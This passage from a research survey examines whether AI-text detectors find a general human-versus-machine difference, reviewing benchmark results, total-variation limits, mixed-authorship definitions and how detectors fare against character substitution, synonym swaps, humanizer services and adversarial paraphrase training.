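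They also ran every generated passage through StealthGPT, a commercial service that rewrites generated text so that detectors will classify it as human. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages. Originality.ai missed about 5% of those and up to 21% of the short ones, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. The gap between two detectors that had performed almost equally well on unaltered text is a reason for caution about the main results. GPTZero's accuracy evidently depended on features that one rewriting service could remove, and its scores on the original passages had not shown this.

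Jabarian and Imas set a maximum false positive rate in advance, which they call a policy cap, and compared how much generated text each detector still caught. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to detect generated text. At a cap of 0.01%, it still missed only about 1% of most models' texts. But 0.01% of 1,992 passages is a fifth of a passage, so this cap allowed no false positives in the sample. A detector with no false positives on 1,992 passages could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.15%, at 95% confidence.

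The human and generated passages were also less closely matched than the design suggests. Their lengths are similar, at 80 words for human Amazon reviews and 77 for GPT-4.1's, but a standard formula based on word and sentence length puts the human reviews at a seventh-grade reading level and GPT-4.1's at a thirteenth-grade level. Half of the human passages come from novels, and some old excerpts contain no full stops, which pushes the formula to an absurd grade of 45. A crude measure of style might therefore have separated many of these passages too.

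### False positives on older human texts

Other researchers have since tested newer versions on texts almost certainly written without a chatbot. Epoch AI, a research group, tested 495 passages by published bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. When the group gave three current models short prompts to write about a topic, Pangram caught all 297 results and GPTZero all but two. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that an earlier version of Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 abstracts, though it missed between 27% and 45% of abstracts that a language model had rewritten,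 depending on the field. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both companies' detectors flagged very few of the essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release.

This is good evidence that the low false positive rates are real, at least for English prose of a few hundred words from before 2022. It also counts against the typicality view, because scientific abstracts are highly conventional and that view predicts that detectors will flag conventional human prose.

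Pangram and GPTZero both score above 97% on most benchmark categories, but they can disagree about texts of unknown origin. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as generated and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero disagreed with Pangram about 108 of the "generated" articles, more than a fifth, and 10 of the "human" ones. Nobody knows which detector was right, but at least one was wrong about each of those 118 articles.

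### Detection without labelled examples

A trained detector may have learned some quirk of its training set. Proponents of a general difference therefore value evidence from detectors that had no such training set, and the high recall of Binoculars on ChatGPT's texts was the first strong evidence of this kind.

The regularity Binoculars found in 2024 was real and spanned several models, but it did not last. Adam and colleagues tested Binoculars on the generators of late 2025 with its threshold set at 1% false positives. It caught 42% of generated essays, 22% of creative writing, 2% of paper reviews, 1% of product reviews and no abstracts. Its AUROC on abstracts was 0.40, worse than guessing. Adam and colleagues sell a competing product, and they ran the method with two Llama 2 models instead of the original Falcon pair, so the exact numbers deserve caution. Still, they plausibly attribute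 the poor results to the age of the models Binoculars uses. The method needs open models whose predictions resemble what the generator writes, and models from 2023 no longer predict the text of current chatbots well.

People can also learn to detect generated text. In Gehrmann and colleagues' 2019 experiment, students without help did barely better than chance. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked people who often used chatbots for their own writing to label 300 articles and explain their decisions. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong on one article. They relied heavily on vocabulary that chatbots overuse, but also cited subtler qualities such as formality, originality and clarity. None of them had studied a labelled dataset, so an artifact such as stray line breaks or double spaces cannot explain their success.

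Chatbots have recently reached the same level. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave general-purpose models a single document and a prompt, without examples or tools, and asked who had written the prose. One of the paper's twelve authors works at Pangram. On 36,427 documents from 24 datasets, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were 94% to 95% accurate. Without the human texts that a model had polished, which Pangram counts differently, they were 98% to 99% accurate, compared with 98% for Pangram 4.1. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 human texts as machine-written. Because the models might have memorised public datasets, Desai and colleagues also tested them on 200 stories from after their training had ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower. The ability is new, as GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about 55% of the time on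 a smaller sample. Across 61 models, accuracy closely tracked general ability.

When asked for reasons, the models cited much the same traits that earlier studies of generated prose had described. Trained classifiers, experienced readers and prompted chatbots therefore reach similar verdicts in different ways, so they probably don't all depend on an accident in one company's data. The three methods are not fully independent, because all of them involve long exposure to chatbot writing. Russell and colleagues' successful readers used chatbots frequently, and the newest chatbots learned from a web that contains a lot of generated text and many discussions of how to spot it.

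### The reply to the typicality view

Wolff and Wolff made two complaints. They held that detectors learn surface statistics, and that they learn them for generated text only.

A defender can answer the first objection by saying that a surface statistic may still be a fact about authorship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some turn of phrase occurs in one generated text in 50 and in one human text in 5,000. Finding it multiplies the odds of a machine author by 100. Two such phrases, if they occur independently, multiply the odds by 10,000. A few of them together come close to settling who wrote the text, though none reveals anything deep about how machines and people write. If the same habits turn up in models from several companies, on many topics, then the detector has found a real difference between two populations of texts, even though the difference lies in word choice. This also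 explains why Jabarian and Imas found more errors on short passages, which offer fewer such cues.

Chatbots from different companies may share writing habits because of how they are trained. Their makers take a base model, which only continues text, and train it further to follow instructions and please human raters. If raters everywhere reward similar qualities, the chatbots will come to write in similar ways.

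Hard negative mining answers the second complaint. It collects the human writing that the detector, at that stage of training, scores as most like generated text. A detector that knew only what generated text looks like could stop flagging these texts only by raising its threshold for everything, and it would then miss more generated text. Pangram's detector stopped flagging nearly all of them while remaining accurate on generated text, so it must have learned something about how conventional human prose differs from generated prose. Wolff and Wolff found this knowledge missing, but they tested a detector without this kind of training, so their result is weak evidence about detectors that have had it.

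### Why high scores do not settle the question

The reply establishes that human writing differs from the output of current chatbots, but not that the difference is general. A detector that had learned something that distinguishes any language model from any person would score nearly perfectly on a benchmark that pairs human texts with answers from the chatbots of the past few years. So would a detector that had learned a long list of habits those chatbots happen to share. The score is equally likely under either hypothesis, so it gives no reason to prefer one. Enlarging the benchmark from two thousand texts to a million would make the score more precise but would not solve this problem.

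The companies' own descriptions fit the second detector at least as well. Emi and Spero write that mirrors make the classifier rely on "specific characteristics of LLM writing", and their examples of giveaways include the word "delve". They predicted in 2024 that their detector would maintain its performance as models improved, but Pangram (2026) lists better recall on the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models among the reasons for its version 3.3. Adam and colleagues concede that scores on familiar kinds of data are "overly optimistic", and say that a detector like theirs may handle text from GPT-2 and OPT, two older and weaker base models, poorly. If detectors had learned a general difference between human and machine writing, weak models should be the easiest to catch. The title of *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) suggests that detectors also struggle with newer base models.

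When Pangram examined how version 3.3.2 of its detector represents generated texts internally, the texts clustered by model family, although the company had not given the detector information about which model wrote each one. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the models they tested identified the right developer for at most 35% of texts from the other eight. These results show that such systems readily recognise particular styles, which would be enough to detect a text by a familiar model. They do not refute the general view, because a detector can learn several distinct signatures and also a feature common to all of them.

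The human half of the benchmarks has a similar limit. To be sure that no chatbot was involved, Emi and Spero used texts from 2021 or earlier, Jabarian and Imas texts from before 2020, and Epoch AI texts from before 2022, so none of the writers could have picked up phrases from chatbots. People who read generated prose every day may write differently, and researchers cannot easily measure false positives on their writing because they can no longer be certain who wrote what. Desai and colleagues had this problem with 812 recent news articles that Pangram 4.1 had labelled human. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of them, about fifty times its rate on the older texts, and the researchers could not tell whether these were false positives or generated articles that Pangram had missed.

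## The view that text holds no single difference between human and machine

Some researchers doubt that machines in general write differently from people, and detectors' high benchmark scores do not show whether they do. Part of the researchers' case is mathematical and concerns how well any detector can perform when human and generated texts overlap. The other part is conceptual and concerns texts that a person and a model produced together.

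### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the overlap between human and machine text limits the AUROC of every detector. They measure how far apart the two sources are by their total variation distance, or TV. For any set of possible texts, such as all texts without a spelling mistake, a generated text and a human text each have some chance of belonging to it. TV is the largest difference between those two chances across all possible sets. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

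Suppose that 60% of generated texts and 40% of human texts contain a semicolon, and that the two sources are otherwise identical. The total variation distance between them is then 0.2.

The proof is short. The texts that a detector flags at some threshold are one such collection, so its recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV:

recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, and this inequality gives the highest position the curve can have. Since recall cannot exceed 1 either, the largest possible area is

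AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, that is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. For a TV of 0.9, it is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible recall at a false positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.9, a detector's AUROC can be almost perfect even though it misses at least 9% of generated texts. The best detector may also fall short of the AUROC ceiling. In the semicolon example, the best detector can only check for semicolons, and its AUROC is 0.6.

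*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the same limit as an error rate. If human and generated texts are equally common, the best possible detector misclassifies (1 − TV)/2 of them, which is 40% at a TV of 0.2 and 5% at 0.9. Perfect detection would require that no person could write a text that the model could also produce.

### The reply: collect more text

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the ceiling but point out that more samples raise it. Whether a single text contains a semicolon reveals little about its source, but among 100 texts from the same source, about 60 will contain one if a machine wrote them and about 40 if people did, so a cut-off at 50 will nearly always identify the source.

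Their proof generalises this. It takes the collection with the largest gap, counts how many of the n texts fall into it, and puts the cut-off halfway between the two expected counts. The chance of a misleading count shrinks exponentially as n grows. To reach a target AUROC of A, it is enough to have

n = (1/TV²) × ln(2 / (1 − A))

For an AUROC of 0.95 at a TV of 0.2, this gives 25 × ln 40, or 93 texts. Halving the TV quadruples the number of texts, to 369 at 0.1 and 1,476 at 0.05. The proof establishes only that this many texts are enough, although the theorem uses a notation that normally marks a minimum requirement. In the semicolon example, about a third as many would be enough.

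The formula requires independent texts that all come from one source. Chakraborty and colleagues have in mind a social media account with a long history of posts, which comes close to meeting this requirement if its owner writes all of the posts or generates all of them. A teacher usually has one essay, and its sentences depend on one another. A second theorem covers dependent samples by adding terms that grow with the strength of the dependence, ρ, which runs from 0 to 1. If every sentence in an essay depends on the others to the same degree, the theorem's condition can hold only when ρ is below about half of TV. At a TV of 0.2 and a ρ of 0.15, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee detection however long the essay is, although a detector might still work.

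Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news and Wikipedia passages. A simple word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 on single texts and 0.97 on pairs from the same source. If the scores follow bell curves, a second independent text should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else probably contributed to the gain, perhaps the many extra training examples that pairing creates.

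### What TV is today

Neither result shows whether detectors work now, because that depends on the size of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better language models have a smaller TV from human writing, and they acknowledge that this is hard to check. They tested it on artificial three-token sequences, where larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 with web text, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups and replacing every token with its group. The estimated TV fell as the models grew. But this grouping hides most of what distinguishes one writer from another, and GPT-2 is a base model, not a chatbot.

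*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and treats detection as temporary, because training aims to make models write like people. That is true of base models, which do write more like people than chatbots do, but the further training that turns them into chatbots does not require their answers to be as varied as human prose. A more capable chatbot's writing could therefore stay just as far from human writing, or move further away.

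Detectors provide better evidence about TV, because recall minus the false positive rate can never exceed it. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram's recall was at least 97% with no false positives, so TV was at least 0.97 for those passages, apart from sampling error. But a small difference between the two rates doesn't show that TV is small, as Garland (2026) notes in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, because a poor detector can fail on well-separated texts. For example, Binoculars caught none of the recent scientific abstracts, while GPTZero caught almost all of them.

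So the strong version of the argument, that human and generated text are already nearly indistinguishable, is wrong for ordinary chatbot output and human prose from before 2020. But the 0.97 figure would change with a different model, prompt or group of writers. Sadasivan and colleagues state their theorem for any two distributions, including one person's writing and the output of a model trained to mimic that person.

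### Many human writers, many machines

Schnell argues that human writing has no standard distribution for a detector to learn, and that a model has no single distribution either, because its output varies with its version, settings and instructions, and with any later revision. Geng and Poibeau (2025) add in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that detectors usually target only part of what models can write, probably the text that common, direct prompts produce.

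Every pair of human and machine writers can differ without any one difference holding across all pairs. Suppose that contractions such as "don't" appear in 90% of texts by one group of people and 10% of texts by one model, and that the figures are reversed for a second group and a second model. Within either pair, contractions are a strong clue, and the total variation distance (TV) is at least 0.8. If the two pairs are pooled in equal parts, half of the human texts and half of the machine texts contain contractions, so contractions no longer help tell them apart. A detector that relied on contractions after learning from the first pair alone would score an AUROC of 0.1 on the second.

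Both sides of the debate appeal to the variety of human writing. Chakraborty and colleagues think it will keep TV above zero, since no model is likely to match the whole human population exactly. Garland thinks it makes false accusations unavoidable, since a model need only write like some people. Both can be right. If a model writes exactly like 5% of people and nothing like the rest, the overall TV is 0.95 and the best detector has an AUROC of 0.975. But that detector cannot distinguish the 5%'s texts from the model's, so it must flag both at the same rate.

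Under Garland's general formula, if a writer's distribution lies within a distance δ of the machine's, a detector's false positive rate for that writer is at least its recall minus δ. If 10% of students are within 0.05 of the machine, a detector with 80% recall wrongly flags at least 75% of their essays, or 7.5% of all honest essays. To keep the rate below 1% for every student, it could catch at most 6% of generated essays. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured how many students write that much like a chatbot.

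Such writers appear to have been rare in at least one sample. Given Pangram's recall on Jabarian and Imas's passages, and a false positive rate that was probably below 0.15%, Garland's formula implies that writers within 0.05 of the machine wrote at most about one in 600 of the human passages. But none of those passages was a student's answer to a set question. Garland expects students' writing to be closer to a machine's in a 500-word summary of an assigned article, and further from it in a personal reflection.

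Zeng and colleagues calculated the average distance between pairs of texts in an encoder's representation space. Their measurements show how much the choice of texts matters.

| Pairs of texts | Unaltered collection | RAID, with altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Two generated texts | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Two human texts | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| One human and one generated | 1.60 | 0.79 |

In the unaltered collection, human and generated texts were far apart. On RAID, two human texts were on average further from each other than a human text was from a generated one, so the human texts there hardly formed a single group. The two collections differ in more than the alterations, so it is unclear what caused the change. Detection on RAID is still possible, since Zeng and colleagues' detector did well there.

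### What "AI-generated" refers to

All the arguments so far assume that each text has one source. But authorship depends on how a text was produced, and a person and a model may take turns producing it. Schnell reports that he chose the problem for his own paper, and that GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures and wrote parts of early drafts. He then rewrote most sections, sometimes with a model correcting the language.

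Schnell describes the label on such a text as the result of applying a rule to the text's history. The rule might count a text as generated if any machine-written words remain, if most of the words came from a model, or if the main argument did. These rules can disagree, and a detector's accuracy always measures how well it reproduces the rule behind its training labels. Published definitions vary. Geng and Poibeau quote one that covers text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which would include a person's essay after a grammar check. Another requires the text to be cohesive and grammatical, which would exclude a model's incoherent output.

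In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) formalize five definitions of AI text from the detection literature and add two. They start from a record of whether each token came from the person, the model or both. Suppose a student writes 14 sentences of a 20-sentence essay and a model writes the other six, which contain 30% of the words. Two of the six give a counterargument that the student requested, and the other four are the conclusion. The course rules allow students to ask for counterarguments but not for conclusions.

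| Definition | Result for this essay |
|---|---|
| Whole document, generated if the model wrote at least half | Human |
| Whole document, generated if the model wrote at least a quarter | Generated |
| Sentence by sentence | 6 sentences generated |
| Sentence by sentence, counting only prompts that break the rules | 4 sentences generated |
| Comparison with a reference collection of human writing | Depends on which phrases the collection contains |

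The last definition does not depend on who wrote the text. A stock phrase from the model counts as human if it appears in the collection, and an original phrase by the student counts as generated if it does not. The formal definitions also treat a sentence that the student wrote and the model corrected as mixed, and leave it out of the model's share, so an essay that a model corrected from beginning to end could count as entirely human.

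To compare detectors under these definitions, Dycke and colleagues asked 99 people to write texts in an editor that logged every keystroke, prompt and suggestion. Each session lasted about 90 minutes and included one text written without help and three written with a model. The detectors often did well under some definitions but not all. A detector's ranking may therefore depend on which definition is used, and many benchmarks don't specify one.

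Even a better detector could not distinguish identical texts produced in different ways. Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, imagines two researchers who end up with the same wording. One let a model construct the argument and accepted it unread, while the other developed it over a long exchange and checked each step. Las Vergnas also ran a few informal trials with the detector Pangram, in which the labels for unchanged sentences changed when the surrounding text did. There were too few trials to estimate an error rate, but they are a reason not to read such a label as a fact about the individual sentence.

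Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that students often write with help from AI, ranging from brainstorming to complete drafts, so classifying their work as either human or machine is "not merely inadequate but meaningless". They add that a person could have written any text a model produces, and that outside experiments nobody can check whether a detector's result is correct.

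### Texts with only one author

One objection to Bassett and colleagues is that some texts have a clear origin. A researcher can collect unedited chatbot essays and human essays written before chatbots existed, and good detectors separate the two sets almost perfectly. The distinction is still meaningful for these texts, even though texts between these extremes are harder to classify. Dycke and colleagues agree that a single label for a whole document is suitable for finding generated propaganda or networks of automated accounts, where a person is unlikely to have rewritten each text. Las Vergnas accepts that high accuracy on such texts is compatible with his argument, which concerns what a detector reveals about someone's intellectual work.

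The point that a person could have written any generated text also proves less than Bassett and colleagues suggest. It rules out certainty, but as Schnell notes, a text that a machine is far more likely than a person to produce is still strong evidence that a machine wrote it.

But the reply works only for texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, and a detector with two labels has to give one of them to mixed texts too. In Desai and colleagues' test, the best chatbots made most of their errors on human texts that a model had polished, and many of those errors reflect a disagreement about what to call such texts. More training data could teach a detector to label these texts either way, but it could not determine which label a school or publisher should use.

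Generated text also overlaps more with human writing when part of it is human-like. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends Chakraborty and colleagues' argument to this case. It finds that when a share α of the text is human-like, the effective total variation distance between human and machine text falls from TV to (1 − α) × TV. If half of the text is human-like, the distance halves, and a detector needs about four times as much text for the same guarantee.

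## What detectors do when generated text is altered

If a detector has learned a general difference between human and machine writing, it should still label a generated text as generated after the text is altered. Alteration studies are mostly a cleaner test of this than texts of mixed authorship, because a program or a second language model makes the changes. No person adds any writing, so the correct label stays the same.

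A detector's failure on altered text means different things depending on the kind of change. Replacing letters with look-alikes produces text unlike anything a person or a model writes. Substituting synonyms or training the generator further can make the text more like human writing, or at least less like the model's usual output. A full rewrite by another model replaces most of the wording and introduces that model's habits.

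### Character changes

In *SilverSpeak*, replacing even a few letters with look-alikes greatly weakened the correlation between detectors' verdicts and true authorship. The correlation, averaged over six text detectors and one test for a watermark (a hidden statistical signal that a generator adds to its output), was 0.64 on unaltered text. It fell to 0.17 at the lightest level of replacement and to −0.01 when the experimenters replaced every letter they could.

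As the replacements increased, Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and two RoBERTa classifiers labelled more and more texts as human. DetectGPT and Ghostbuster, a classifier that works from small language models' token probabilities, did the same at first and then switched to labelling almost everything as generated. The default label a study would report for these two detectors therefore depends on how heavily it altered the text.

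For detectors that use probabilities, *SilverSpeak* attributes the shift to the broken tokenization, which produces rare fragments with low probabilities and so raises the text's perplexity to the level of human writing. The paper also lists the larger number of tokens as a cause, but perplexity is an average per token, so extra tokens raise it only if they are improbable. This explanation fits Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, but it does not explain why DetectGPT, which the paper treats in the same way, ended with the opposite verdict.

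The paper removed the final layer of one classifier and mapped its internal representations of scientific abstracts. Unaltered human and generated abstracts formed separate clusters, while altered abstracts of both kinds mixed together in a third. The classifier therefore represented altered text differently from both unaltered classes, and may have labeled it "human" only because it had no third label.

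Invisible characters, like look-alike letters, are easy to remove. When Shill and Nandi stripped them out, 97% of the texts matched their originals exactly, and all nine detectors returned to their normal recall. But cleaning with a much larger table of look-alike characters changed 15% of texts that nobody had altered, and four of the nine detectors then flagged more human writing. A detector's score on this kind of test depends largely on whether someone cleaned the text first.

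### Changes towards human habits

Nobody can reverse a synonym substitution, because nothing in the text shows which words were replaced. Shill and Nandi replaced words with synonyms in both human and generated texts. Binoculars' recall fell from 74% to 30%, while the trained classifiers' recall fell much less, from 24% to 16% for RADAR and from 23% to 17% for the RoBERTa classifier. They argue that generated text consists largely of words to which language models assign high probability, so almost any substitute lowers the text's probability, whereas the classifiers rely on features of style that synonyms don't change.

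The synonyms also moved the human texts' scores towards "human", but less far. The generated texts moved by 0.74 of Binoculars' original gap between the two classes' average scores and the human texts by 0.30, which left 0.56 of the gap (1 − 0.74 + 0.30). With synonyms in both classes, the AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.85 on unaltered text. Binoculars could still rank the two kinds of text fairly well, but a threshold set on unaltered text was now in the wrong place because both sets of scores had shifted.

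Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, altered generated text by further training the models that wrote it. They had two small chatbot models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, write news articles and scientific abstracts from real titles, then used preference training to push each model toward the human versions and away from its own. They trained one variant on randomly chosen pairs of human and generated texts, and another on the pairs that differed most on the ten linguistic features that best separated human from generated text.

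The table gives macro-F1 for news articles by Llama. The last two detectors had trained on the original Llama's articles.

| Detector | Original Llama | Trained on random pairs | Trained on selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| RADAR | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| MAGE, a classifier trained on 27 models | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Linear classifier using linguistic features | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
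| RoBERTa classifier | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

A detector that gives every text the same label scores 0.33 on a test with equal numbers of human and generated texts, so Binoculars could no longer separate the two at all. But on Llama's scientific abstracts, a RoBERTa classifier trained on that kind of text still scored at least 0.97 after the first round of extra training, and on Gemma's news articles it stayed at 0.99.

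Pedrotti and colleagues' measurements give little support to the idea that Llama had learned to write like a person. They compared the distribution of 18 linguistic features in human and generated news, using a divergence that is 0 when two distributions are identical. After training on selected pairs, the divergence fell sharply for the variety of words within a stretch of 100 (from 0.405 to 0.052) and also fell for clause length (from 0.149 to 0.065), but it rose for average word length (from 0.274 to 0.561). After training on random pairs, 13 of the 18 features were further from human writing than before. A measure of overall separation, which is 1 when the groups are completely distinct, barely changed (from 0.763 to 0.764). Even so, training on random pairs damaged most detectors' performance more than training on selected pairs did.

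So Llama's articles had become different from the ones the detectors were developed on, without becoming more human on most of the features measured. The typicality view predicts this pattern. The evidence is not conclusive, since the detectors may rely on features other than those 18, and some of these other features may have moved towards human writing. Human raters, who chose the generated article in each pair, mostly scored between 40% and 60% before and after the training. Their accuracy on Llama's articles rose slightly, but it was so close to chance that the rise means little.

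### Rewriting by another model

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) report the worst recent result for commercial detectors in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, from 2013–2015 and 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three versions of each: one polished from the original abstract, one polished with access to the full article, and one written from the article alone. The researchers then ran every version through one commercial rewriting service that promises to make generated text pass as human.

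Before this step, Pangram 3.2 caught 87% of Gemini's versions of the recent abstracts and GPTZero caught 62%. Afterwards, they caught 3% and 4%. Pangram's mean score for the recent abstracts fell to between 0.03 and 0.04. The rank correlation between the two detectors, which measures how similarly they order the texts, fell from 0.736 to 0.188.

The fall in agreement doesn't show that Pangram and GPTZero were measuring different things all along. When nearly all scores are close to zero, tiny differences decide the order, so two detectors can rank the texts differently even if they respond to much the same features. The fall in recall doesn't have this problem, but Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning. Other evidence suggests that rewriting often damages meaning. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 11 commercial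 services, and each changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any.

Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, report almost the opposite result for a detector built at Pangram, which caught 97% of rewritten student essays at its default threshold. The results of a third study, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), fall between the two. The table shows the percentage of generated texts that each company's detector labelled as generated, before and after rewriting.

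| Texts | Pangram's detector | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays (Masrour and colleagues) | 100 → 97 | 96 → 35 |
| Peer reviews | 100 → 45, with another 48 labelled "mixed" | 97 → 87 |
| Recent scientific abstracts (Karr and colleagues) | 87 → 3 | 62 → 4 |

Differences between the rewriting services explain part of the gap. Masrour and colleagues sorted 19 tools into three tiers by how well their output read, and concentrated on the eight in the top tier. The service that Karr and colleagues used was in the bottom tier, and the final detector was not trained on its output. Masrour and colleagues left it out deliberately, because training a detector on all three tiers raised its false positive rate on human essays from about 3.4% to 6%.

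But that service is not especially good at evading detectors in general. Wang and colleagues took scores from a public leaderboard for October 2026, on which seven commercial detectors rated 11 services' rewrites of 33 source texts. The services' average "human" scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.96. The service in Karr and colleagues' study had the lowest, so the detectors recognised most of its output. Perhaps the detector companies had trained on that output in the meantime, or the service may work better on scientific abstracts than on the leaderboard's essays, emails and blog posts. In either case, the near-total failure seems specific to one combination of detector version, service and type of text. The same caution applies to good results, including the test by Jabarian and Imas in which Pangram withstood a rewriting service and GPTZero did not.

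The choice of threshold also matters, because a detector set to avoid false positives more strictly is more likely to miss generated text whose score has fallen. Masrour and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 3.4% of human essays, far more than Pangram reports for its commercial versions. Pangram 3.2 flagged none of the abstracts from 2013–2015 in Karr and colleagues' study.

Rewriting can also make text more likely to be flagged. In the peer-review study, GPTZero flagged 3% of human reviews that a model had polished. After the rewriting step it flagged 66% of them, while Pangram's rate rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%. Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and a simple log-likelihood score labelled every rewritten review human, whether a person or a model had written the original. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) had a small language model lightly rewrite ChatGPT's answers, and the AUROC of every detector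 in its benchmark stayed the same or rose. The paper attributes this to recognisable patterns that the small model added. Heavier rewriting moved the scores towards the threshold but not clearly into the human range.

### Training detectors on altered text

The standard reply to these failures is to include altered text in training. RADAR, which Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, introduced, was an early attempt. It trains a detector and a paraphraser, a model that rewords text, against each other:

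1. A language model continues the openings of 160,000 web documents, which gives a generated counterpart for each human text.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the generated texts. Its reward for each rewrite is the probability of "human" that the detector assigns, so it learns to avoid detection.
3. The detector trains on the human texts, the generated texts and the paraphrases. Each kind of generated text counts half, so that the two together weigh as much as the human texts.
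4. Steps 2 and 3 alternate until the detector stops improving on texts outside the training set.

RADAR outperformed six other detectors on text reworded by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a paraphraser not used in its training. Its average AUROC was 0.857, and the best of the other detectors reached 0.651. DetectGPT fell from 0.867 on unaltered text to 0.434 on the reworded text. On unaltered text, RADAR scored 0.856, slightly below the best rival's 0.904.

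RADAR had learned to ignore one kind of change on one kind of text, and later studies found that this robustness did not extend to every kind of writing. In Pedrotti and colleagues' news test, RADAR still caught 62% of articles by the Llama trained on random pairs, at a false positive rate of 1%, while MAGE and another supervised detector caught almost none. But its macro-F1 on unaltered scientific abstracts was only 0.38, and Masrour and colleagues found that it flagged 52% of human student essays at its default threshold.

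Masrour and colleagues instead put both human and generated documents through the rewriting tools and kept the original labels, so that the detector would learn to disregard the rewriting. At the default threshold, this raised recall on rewritten essays from 73% to 97%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 0.27% to 3.4%. When the two versions were compared at the same false positive rate of 5%, recall rose only from 95.7% to 98.3%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from the detector flagging text of any kind more often. The version trained without rewritten text had already scored most rewritten essays above most human ones, though often not above its threshold.

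At the default threshold, their detector also caught 93% of the texts produced by a rewriter they had trained specifically to defeat it. They attribute this to patterns that the rewriter's underlying language model leaves behind. This is a good result, although the same team built both the detector and the attack.

In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence on training. They trained a detector on 1.55 million texts, including many with the alterations in the RAID benchmark, and varied whether a cleaning step removed odd characters from the training texts, the test texts or both. All recall figures in this table are at a 1% false positive rate.

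| Training and testing | Recall, look-alike letters | Recall, invisible characters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on cleaned text, tested without cleaning | 11% | 1% |
| Trained on altered text, tested without cleaning | 86% | 74% |
| Trained on altered text, tested with cleaning | 97% | 97% |

Cleaning the training texts by itself made the detector worse, because it turned many altered copies into duplicates of the originals, so the detector was never trained on the alterations. Cleaning the test texts solved the problem for these two kinds of alteration but made almost no difference to the other ten categories in the benchmark, including paraphrase. Adding more paraphrases to the training set did not improve the best version of the detector either.

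A version of the detector trained on about six times as much RAID data, with the same alterations, gained only about half a percentage point of recall on RAID and lost 3.4 points on MAGE's collection, which covers other types of writing. Detectors that specialise in one benchmark lose even more on other text. Two systems that each caught about 96% of generated texts on RAID, at a false positive rate of 5%, had balanced accuracies of 45% and 56% on text that ChatGPT had translated, summarised or paraphrased. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of human and generated texts that a detector labels correctly, so guessing gives 50%. Mady and colleagues' own detector reached about 84% on these altered texts, against nearly 100% on ordinary ChatGPT answers, even though it had trained on texts from the same collection. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of matched original and rewritten texts, cites a similar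 loss of 12 to 13 points for fine-tuned encoders on this material.

Training on altered text helps when the alterations resemble those in the training set. A detector that had learned a general difference between human and machine writing should not need retraining for each kind of alteration. But a general difference could still exist that none of these detectors has found.

### Which results separate the three claims

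Many of the failures are compatible with all three views. When a rewritten abstract passes as human, a supporter of the typicality view can say that it no longer resembles generated text. A believer in a general difference can blame the detector's training, and a doubter can say that the rewrite resembles the writing of some group of people. Karr and colleagues' figures show only that two products could be evaded.

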